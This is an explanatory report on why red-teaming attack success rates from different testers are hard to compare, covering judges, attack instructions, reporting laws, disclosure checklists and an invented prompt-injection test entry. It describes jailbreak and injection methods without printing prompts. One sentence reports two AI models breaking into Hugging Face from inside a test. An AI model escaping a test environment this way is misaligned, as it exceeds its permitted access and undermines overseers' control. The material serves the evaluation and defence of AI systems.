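Stanford's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) also uses HarmBench, with quite different results. It combines HarmBench with four other benchmarks and uses two language models to grade the answers from 0 (harmful) to 1 (harmless). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), DeepSeek R1 scored 0.47 on the HarmBench part. Its average over all five benchmarks was much higher, at 0.87, slightly above the 0.84 of xAI's Grok-4.

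The two HarmBench results for R1 don't contradict each other, because three different versions of the test share that name. HELM sends the requests unchanged, as Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* explains, while the original benchmark wraps them in 16 attack methods and uses a different judge. Cisco uses its own program and a mix of software and human checking.

Adding an attack can also change the ranking. Kaiyom and colleagues reran nine models with machine-generated text added to the requests, and scores fell 26% on average. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third place to sixth, behind an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had scored far lower on the plain requests.

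Two firms that sell data and testing to AI developers had people write the attacks. One of them, Scale AI, had ten full-time red teamers write 1,000 prompts for *Adversarial Robustness*, nearly all without a particular model in mind, and judge the answers. Scale ranks models only by serious violations, and three specialists must agree before an answer counts as one.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) reports a test in which the data company Appen had 26 red teamers write 726 US English prompts on illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. The prompts form 363 pairs, each with one prompt that includes an image and one text-only prompt that uses the same attack strategy. Seventeen people rated the answers from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", and the attack success rate apparently includes mildly harmful answers.

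Some of the same models appear in these tests, although the versions may differ slightly.

| Test | Prompts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, automated jailbreaks | 50 | 86% | 36% | 96% | 64% |
| Appen, written attacks | 726 | 19% | about 11% | not tested | not tested |
| Scale AI, serious harm only | 1,000 | 6.7% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

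Llama's failure rate is 96% in Cisco's test, the second-highest of six models, and 1.0% in Scale's, the second-lowest of eight. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even with only 50 prompts. The order of Scale's top three models is mostly noise, though. Its stated margins are 0.8 points for both Gemini and Llama and 1.0 for Claude, so any of the three could be the most robust.

The number of ratings can make a test look larger than it is. Appen collected 47,408 ratings, about 16 for each answer, but the test had 726 prompts. The repeated ratings make the verdict on each answer more reliable.

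Some vendors publish a ratio instead of a rate. The Cloud Security Alliance repeated a finding by Enkrypt AI, another security company, that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. Since R1's failure rate can't exceed 100%, o1's rate in that test must have been at most about 9%. In Cisco's test, o1-preview failed 26% of the time and R1 just under four times as often. Readers who saw only the two headlines couldn't tell that the tests gave different results for o1.

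Newer tests tend to be bigger. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's results for 15 closed models, each tested with 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks within longer conversations. Failure rates on the single prompts ranged from 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% for Amazon's Nova Micro. The largest margin of error was 2.11 points, compared with about 13 points for a mid-range rate in Cisco's 2025 test. However, a smaller margin of error doesn't make these rates easier to compare with Appen's or Scale's.

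### What two rates must have in common

Chouldechova and colleagues explain why by analogy with a drug trial. Two-year survival on a new drug can't be meaningfully compared with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. Attack success rates are also estimates of an underlying quantity, so two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. They call this condition conceptual coherence. The comparison they criticise, between the best of 392 responses and a single response, doesn't meet it.

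To specify what a rate measures, a tester has to state which harmful requests an attacker might make, what the attacker may do, and what counts as success. Cisco and Scale differ on all three. Cisco drew its requests from HarmBench and let a program search for a wording that worked on each model. Scale's red teamers wrote their own prompts and sent each one once to every model. The definitions of success differ most on misinformation. HarmBench covers it, but Scale has no "high harm" category for it and also counts a phishing email as a lesser harm. A model that wrote fake news for both testers could therefore fail Cisco's test and keep a perfect score in Scale's ranking.

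Each rate must also be a good estimate of the quantity it stands for, which Chouldechova and colleagues call measurement validity. They give an example from Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies and used them to compare 17 jailbreaking methods. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against the policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that were plainly allowed. The adult content prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such questions doesn't make a model unsafe, so part of the reported success rate reflects the choice of prompts.

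A shared judge can create a false gap between models, as it can between languages, by making different mistakes on each. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models each fail on half of all probes and the judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. In practice, two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

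Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, and their argument still allows some comparisons between different testers' rates. Two firms could check each other's results if they agreed on the requests, the attacker's resources and the definition of success. Outside testers seldom do this, partly because each has its own method to promote.

### Eight judges and the same answers

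Many researchers don't define success themselves. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judging model, and only 5 developed their own. Some papers fall into more than one group. The search covered papers available by June 2025 in major academic venues, so it leaves out most company reports.

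Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They collected 2,080 answers from two small Llama models under two kinds of attack and graded them all with eight automated judges from the reviewed papers. The judges ranged from a search for refusal phrases to GPT-4o with detailed instructions. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 answers to the weaker attack by hand.

The reported per-model success rates on those 1,040 answers ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The lowest and highest rates were both for the same 520 answers from Llama 3.

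| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 2 looks like the weaker model when scored with the HarmBench classifier and the stronger one when scored with OpenAI's filter. The human annotator found no real difference. After accounting for the number of comparisons, the HarmBench gap could be chance, but the gap from OpenAI's filter is slightly too large for that.

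The two judges made different errors. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that the annotator counted as harmful, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's filter flagged 34 answers that the annotator considered harmless, nearly all of them refusals. The filter processes the answer without the request, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can trigger it. This makes it a poor judge of attack success, even if it works well as a filter.

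Judges also disagree about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, while two others treated it as a parody that wouldn't mislead anyone. Even one judge's scores can produce different rates, depending on the cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, but 1.3% when only 5s did.

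The eight judges all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers (89%), but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator considered harmful. When failures are rare, judges can agree on nearly every answer and still disagree on most of the failures that the rate counts.

Large differences did persist across judges. The stronger attack, which disables a model's tendency to refuse by altering its internal workings, scored between 58 and 91 points higher than the weaker one under all eight judges. The study has only one human annotator, two old models and English requests from a single dataset, so its error rates may not apply to newer judges. It is still good evidence that a gap of a few points between two low rates means little without a check on the judge.

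### Instructions to the attackers

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions telling attackers what to look for varied in thirteen ways. Some attackers received a single sentence and others more than 500 words. Anthropic's 2022 instructions gave attackers a broad goal, to "make the AI behave badly", while other exercises named one area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

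Feffer and colleagues simulated red teaming, varying only the instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them against each of five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers.

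| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of attacks or harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Examples probably give the attacker a pattern to imitate. The lower rate with definitions is more surprising. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may make refusals more likely, but didn't test this.

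More detail about the risk lowered the success rate for physical harm, from 14.6% with a general instruction to 12.5% with a specific one. The rate fell most on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, from 13.9% to 5.3%, presumably because the model has strong safeguards against the best-known dangers. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions worked best. A company could therefore lower its published rate for physical harm without changing the model, by asking its testers for something more specific.

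The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied, than for length, examples and definitions, which came with the original instructions. The comparison of 21.7% with 14.4% groups only five original texts by whether they include examples. Those texts differ in many other ways, and running thousands of attacks doesn't remove those differences. The attackers were also language models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. The main patterns did recur when a stronger model was the attacker, and again when it was the target.

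Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm shifts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31). The two effects are close partly because their five targets were about equally vulnerable. In Conley and Chang's single-prompt test of 15 models, the choice of model matters far more than any wording probably would. The measured features of the instructions explain only about 6% of the variation in the simulation, so Feffer and colleagues seem to go too far in calling a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable". But a difference of seven points is larger than many gaps between models that developers report as progress.

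### When a fixed test supports a comparison

A test can still show which model did better if one tester gives every model the same probes, the same number of attempts and the same judge. Many of the arbitrary choices then affect all the models alike, though the rates may mean little as absolute numbers. In Cisco's comparison, for example, DeepSeek R1 failed on 37 more of the 50 prompts than o1-preview did, and no plausible error by the judge would close that gap.

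GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in fixed tests by Cisco, Appen and Scale, and on HELM's version of HarmBench, where it scored 0.829 and Claude 0.981. These tests used different attacks, judges and definitions of harm, so Claude's advantage probably wasn't an accident of one method. The size of the advantage is much less certain, since GPT-4o's failure rate was 1.7 times Claude's in Appen's test and 4.2 times in Scale's.

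The reply fails if the judge treats the models differently, as in the 14-point gap example. HELM is open to this objection because GPT-4o is both one of its two judges and one of the models being graded, and language models can favour their own answers. Kaiyom and colleagues had practical reasons for the choice. When they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on answers from a particularly unsafe model, it failed to grade 27% of them, mostly because it refused. A judge that refuses to grade the worst answers would make the most dangerous models look safer. Human labels for a sample of each model's answers would show whether the judge is equally accurate for all of them.

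Comparisons over time need the same judges, or at least some overlap. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave Appen's 726 prompts to successors of the models originally tested. They report that attack success rose by 8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 points from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5, but fell for the models from Mistral and Alibaba. Twelve people rated the new answers, compared with 17 in the first round, and Ford and colleagues don't say whether anyone took part in both. If the second group was stricter, some of the increase came from the raters rather than the models, though stricter rating should have raised all four rates, and two fell.

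The published figures also contain an error. Van Doren and Ford put GPT-4o's rate at 19%, but Ford and colleagues now report about 4% for text and 7% with images. GPT-5 scored about 27%, so the reported 8-point rise fits the old figure but not the new ones. The changes reported for the other three families also fit the 2025 rates, which suggests that the error is in the new first-round rates rather than the changes. Until Appen explains the discrepancy, the direction of each change is safer to quote than its size.

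A public test also becomes less informative over time, as the ART benchmark did, and Stanford AIMS already lists HELM's version of HarmBench as saturated. A test that uses only direct requests can miss how poorly a model resists attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have earned a perfect score on FAR.AI's direct requests but had almost no defence against an attack.

Even a sound ranking applies only to the kind of attack tested. Conley and Chang ranked the same 15 models twice, once on single prompts and once on conversations in which the attacker could adapt, and got different orders. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of the single prompts but 24.68% of the attacks in conversations. The failure rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% on single prompts to 7.89% in conversations, the lowest conversation rate of the 15. The prompts differed between the two tests, so the number of turns may not be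 the only cause of these differences.

Conley and Chang's margins of error for the conversations are probably too narrow, because Conley and Chang treat every attack as independent even though a typical conversation contained nearly five attacks. For GPT-5.4, the margin is 3.9 points if all 466 attacks are independent and 8.6 points if only the conversations, of which there were about 97, are independent. In either case, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite is too large to be due to chance.

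Failure rates also depend on the model's settings. In conversations, Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 88.30% of the attacks with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on, so a report that names only "Grok 4.1 Fast" could mean either. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters a finished product would have, and chose many of the prompts because they were known to work. A company choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite for a chatbot could use the conversation results as a reason to test both, but it would need to test them in its own product.

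## Written standards and laws on what a report must contain

Rates from different testers would be easier to compare if every report had to describe the requests, the attacker and the judge in the same way. As of December 2026, no law in Europe or the United States requires this. The EU and California make the largest developers disclose safety tests, but neither sets a minimum number of probes, a list of languages to test or a standard form for red-team results. China sets question counts, but for a fixed test rather than an adaptive attack. The detailed checklists are all voluntary, and published reports only partly meet them.

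### The European Union's code

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing and document it. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In July 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice that explains how to comply. CSET describes the code as voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

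The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the code's part on severe risks. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules. Signatories must always assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. The code lists red teaming, benchmarks and simulations among the acceptable ways to assess them. Much of what red teams publish falls outside these rules. For example, a prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak one user's messages would probably not count as a systemic risk.

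To keep companies from passing with an easy test, the code requires testers to match the abilities of likely attackers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' reporting with the code. Qualified outside evaluators must also assess the model, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company can skip this step if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

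Companies must normally give the EU's AI Office a full report by the time a model goes on the market. The report must contain all results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how the company ran and scored each evaluation, and compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

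Random samples are a good idea because the company can't choose flattering ones, but five are too few to check a success rate. If the judge had misgraded 10% of the answers, five random samples would include none of the misgraded ones 59% of the time. The code's closest thing to a rule on sample size is in its glossary, which lists "large enough sample sizes", statistical power and reported agreement between annotators as examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound.

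The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. A company could apparently comply without publishing any attack success rates.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI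 and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The new powers arrived just after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from inside a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### American laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When they release a new model, they must publish a short report that includes the languages it supports. The law doesn't require them to say which languages they tested, so a report could list 50 supported languages for a model that was red-teamed only in English.

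Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The release report must summarise these risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. These developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

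The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a published summary some legal weight. But the law doesn't define how detailed a summary must be, so a single sentence such as "our testers found no serious weaknesses" could qualify.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

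| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with the most powerful models | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers above $500 million in revenue |
| What they must assess | Four named risks and any other systemic risks they identify | Catastrophic risks, by a method the developer publishes | Severe risks, by a method the developer publishes |
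| What the regulator gets | Full report with results and random samples | Summaries on internal use, and incident reports | Incident reports |
| What the public gets | A summary, where necessary | Framework and release report | Safety protocols |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the Act behind it is enforceable | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |

A company can write one policy for both the EU and the US. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies.

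US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report red-team results to the federal government and told NIST to write guidelines. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) urged that companies also submit detailed logs of how they had fixed the weaknesses found, and that a central body compare reports on different models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the House on 23 July 2026 and would revive federal oversight if Congress passed it. The bill's full title mentions independent evaluation and reporting.

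### China's question counts

China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. The document requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 20 for each of 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first group and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. A national standard based on this document followed in 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use these requirements when they review a chatbot before its public launch.

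Fixed numbers make it easy to tell whether a company has done the test, but they are less useful for showing that a model is safe. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. With only 20 questions on a risk, the upper bound on the failure rate for that risk would be 14% even if every answer were acceptable. The test is also fixed, so a good score is weak evidence that the model would resist an adaptive attacker.

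### What the standards bodies have published

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of 2024 recommends red teaming, and a newer NIST document, 800-2, covers automated evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* refers readers to 800-2 and to a report template from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. No law requires developers to follow any of these documents.

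The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a specification for red teaming any AI system. It will include procedures for documenting and reporting findings, according to the project's catalogue entry at the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and the entry still lists it at registration, the first stage.

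ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* describes a companion specification for systems that answer text prompts with text, which will cover red teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation. ISO lists it as under development, with a working group's draft, although Indiplomacy (2026) reported in April that Singapore had "introduced a new international standard". Companies can currently buy ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a general overview that applies existing software-testing standards to AI.

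The Frontier Model Forum publishes briefs rather than standards. Its advice to report results by language is more specific than anything in the EU code or SB 53, but no company has to follow it, not even the Forum's members.

### Voluntary checklists

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

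| Group | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability and threat at issue, which scores would confirm or rule out a danger, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, their format and scoring, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Drawing out the model's abilities | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used |
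| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or another point of comparison and the reason for choosing it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and no points otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. This is sensible because few readers will look up the original papers to interpret a system card.

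STREAM covers benchmarks on chemical and biological abilities, but not red teaming. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to be useful for red teams too, but warn that they won't be sufficient. The checklist has no item for language, the number of attempts per scenario, or what the attacker learned after a failure. Gray Swan's results show how much the last two matter.

Audit Cards do cover red teaming. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew on 25 earlier works and ten interviews to decide what context a reader needs. They ask for six things:

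- who the evaluators were, including their expertise
- what they evaluated, and when the result will go out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time and computing power they had
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how to request a correction

The report should also justify its methods and state its assumptions and limitations. This checklist covers conflicts of interest better than the others do, but it leaves most technical details to other guides.

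The Canadian principles are part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. Under these principles, evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the languages of the test questions, the exact system and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. They should also report confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In the principles' example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

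Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada adds that a second model with a score of 87 might not be better, because the two intervals overlap. This advice is good when the models take separate tests but too cautious when they answer the same questions. If the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more, the evidence for a difference would be stronger than the overlap suggests. A report can show this by giving the number of questions on which the two models differed.

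Kaur's template for zero results has 22 fields, which a developer would fill in once per type of harm for each model. The fields include what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and successes, how many answers the testers sampled per prompt, how strongly related answers agree, and an upper bound on the failure rate with and without an adjustment for that agreement. The developer must also report how often the same attackers succeed against a model known to be unsafe.

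Developers could publish the counts immediately, but some fields in Kaur's template require data that laboratories don't already hold, contrary to what Kaur argues. One is the attackers' success rate against an acceptable model, which Kaur concedes is hard to estimate. Another is the distance between the test prompts and real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. The template also lacks separate fields for the judge, the safeguards and the language, so a developer could complete all 22 fields and still leave readers unsure whether a result of zero came from a bare model in English or a finished product in seven languages.

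*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer proposal, proposes that developers disclose whether they ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and whether the published results come from a version other than the released one. This matters for red teaming because companies often test several versions in the weeks before a release, as SecureBio did for OpenAI.

### How far published reports meet the checklists

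Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they count, 16 were partly or fully met by one or more of the reports, including eight that were fully met. Each company's best-documented evaluation met fewer, even counting partial compliance: 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google.

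None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They included no sample questions, no full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Signatories of the EU code must now give the AI Office five random samples per evaluation, but they don't have to publish any.

One of their cases shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggested no progress. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers, SecureBio, ran their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used but not how the format might affect the scores.

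Reed and colleagues all co-authored STREAM, so they were grading reports against their own standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports predate STREAM, so the scores describe ordinary practice rather than a failure to comply. Because Reed and colleagues picked companies with unusually detailed reports, other companies' reports were probably worse.

Staufer and colleagues studied a wider range of reports, 20 from 2023 to early 2025, and scored each from 0 to 2 on every part of an audit card. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and lowest on how the developer chose and paid the evaluators (0.15). Seventeen gave no information on that, and 13 gave none on the evaluators' access and resources. DeepSeek's report on R1 averaged 0.22. Scores also varied a lot within one company, with four Google documents ranging from 0.56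 to 1.44.

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, although exact counts are the easiest thing to report. This was presumably the Claude 2 model card's figure of 4 harmful prompts out of 328. None of the nine reported how much related answers agreed with each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

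The newest of those nine documents dates from May 2025, and the best reports have improved since. By Kaur's standard, Anthropic's September 2026 card does better than all nine combined because it gives exact counts for several tests, though not for its main test of harmful requests.

Academic papers aren't obviously better. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scored eight influential papers on eight principles. The two on red teaming or safety evaluation got zero out of two for full reporting and averaged zero on four other principles. One person did most of the scoring, as a trial of the method, so the results are weak evidence about the field. None of these four audits covers a company's system card from 2026, and an updated audit would be more useful than another checklist.

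### A model entry

The entry below is for an invented email assistant called Larkmail. The entry takes its fields on versions, safeguards and grading from STREAM, those on the testers from Audit Cards, and those on counts from Kaur. It adds fields for language and for legitimate work blocked by mistake.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and dates | Larkmail 4.2, tested 5 to 16 October 2026 and released unchanged on 2 November |
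| Configuration | The product as sold, with its system prompt and injection detector on |
| Harm | A hidden instruction in an incoming email makes the assistant forward private messages |
| Rule for success | Any private message reaches the attacker's address, even if the assistant warns the user |
| Judge | A program that reads the outgoing mail log; two people checked all 27 successes and 100 failures and found no errors |
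| Attackers | Six people from an outside firm, who saw each reply and could revise the attack |
| Trials | 60 scenarios with no shared template, ten attempts at each in every language |
| Languages | English, Spanish and Filipino; native speakers adapted each scenario and carried out the attacks |
| Check on the attackers | With the detector off, the same team broke 31 of the 60 English scenarios |
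| Legitimate tasks blocked | 2 of 200 in English, 3 of 200 in Spanish, 9 of 200 in Filipino |
| Unreported tests | One earlier round on version 4.1, with results in an appendix |
| Payment | A fixed fee from Larkmail's maker, whatever the result |
| Withheld | The text of the attacks |

| Language | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | 95% interval for scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 600 | 0 of 60 | 0% to 6.0% |
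| Spanish | 6 of 600 | 2 of 60 | 0.4% to 11.5% |
| Filipino | 21 of 600 | 5 of 60 | 2.8% to 18.4% |

A press release could accurately report that Larkmail stopped 98.5% of 1,800 attacks. The full entry also shows that the English results are consistent with up to 6% of similar scenarios breaking within ten attempts. Those results are still good evidence for the detector, because the same people broke about half of the English scenarios without it.

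Protection looks weaker in Filipino than in English, though the evidence is not conclusive. Five scenarios broke only in Filipino, and none broke only in English. If language made no difference, all five would break only in Filipino about 3% of the time. The detector also blocked more legitimate work in Filipino, so making it stricter there would risk blocking even more. A buyer with many customers in the Philippines should ask for more tests in Filipino before relying on the overall rate.

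The entry fits on about a page and contains nothing that would help an attacker. Its authors would have every figure by the end of the test. The expense comes from the testing itself, especially hiring native speakers and repeating the attacks with the detector off.

### Box-ticking

The Canadian principles warn that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A company could run an easy test, complete every field and advertise a perfect score. Neither STREAM nor Audit Cards would prevent this, because both grade how well a report describes a test, not how good the test was. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to a report that says nobody reviewed the work and explains why.

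A report can also include every required item and still contradict itself. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) includes an invented submission as a model for others, with 2,400 private prompts, a statement of scope and a panel of reviewers. One of its sample claims is that training "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The claim has a confidence interval and would satisfy most checklists.

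McCaslin and colleagues made avoiding superficial compliance one of their four design goals. They dropped items of unclear value to a reader and replaced vague questions with specific ones. For example, instead of requiring developers to explain how they created a test, a checklist can require them to state what experience the question writers had and whether someone else reviewed the answers. They also had five people score two real reports with a near-final version of the checklist, then clarified its wording based on the results.

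That reply is convincing for counts, versions and settings, which a company either states or doesn't, but less so for fields such as "limitations", which a company can fill with generalities. Fixed fields should therefore be few and mostly factual, with room for testers to explain anything unusual.

A reporting format can show readers that a test was easy, though it can't ensure that a company runs a hard one. If Larkmail's testers had broken only 2 of the 60 English scenarios with the detector off, then breaking none with it on would be almost no evidence that the detector works, and readers could see that from the entry.

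## What is withheld, and who may publish

The Larkmail entry leaves out the text of the attacks, as most real reports do. With the text, other testers could rerun the attacks to check the result, but criminals could also use them on Larkmail's customers. Waiting to publish until Larkmail's maker has fixed the weakness only partly solves this, because attacks often work on several companies' models. In Gray Swan's contest, for example, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on all the other models too, so publishing them once Anthropic had fixed Opus 4.5 would still have exposed the rest.

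### What reports include and leave out

Most reports give rates, categories and harmless examples, and leave out anything a reader could copy and use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) do the same in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. They say the jailbreaks combined simple, public techniques, but don't give the prompts. When Barton-Cooper privately reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025, he blacked out parts of the screenshots, which showed instructions for building a chemical weapon.

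| Material | Usual practice | Main reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | Publish | They measure a weakness without explaining how to use it | Anthropic's rates by attempt and by scenario |
| Categories | Publish | They show where a model is weak | The 27 techniques in Gray Swan's contest |
| Harmless examples | Publish | They show what the test was like | Anthropic's email with an instruction to forward messages |
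| Working prompts | Withhold | Anyone could reuse them | Most of the winning attacks in Gray Swan's contest |
| Harmful answers | Withhold | The answer may be dangerous in itself | Barton-Cooper's screenshots |
| Details of the target | Often withhold | They may be confidential or beside the point | The model names in the governments' ten-language test |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information should stay private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Another reason to withhold prompts is that a developer could train its next model on them and spoil the test. A report should state which reason applies to each omission, because readers have more cause to be suspicious of a missing result than of a missing prompt.

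Evaluators can easily show readers what kind of evidence is missing by listing what they redacted. In a LessWrong comment on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato wrote that the evaluators had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had affected the conclusions, though readers still have to take the evaluators' word for that.

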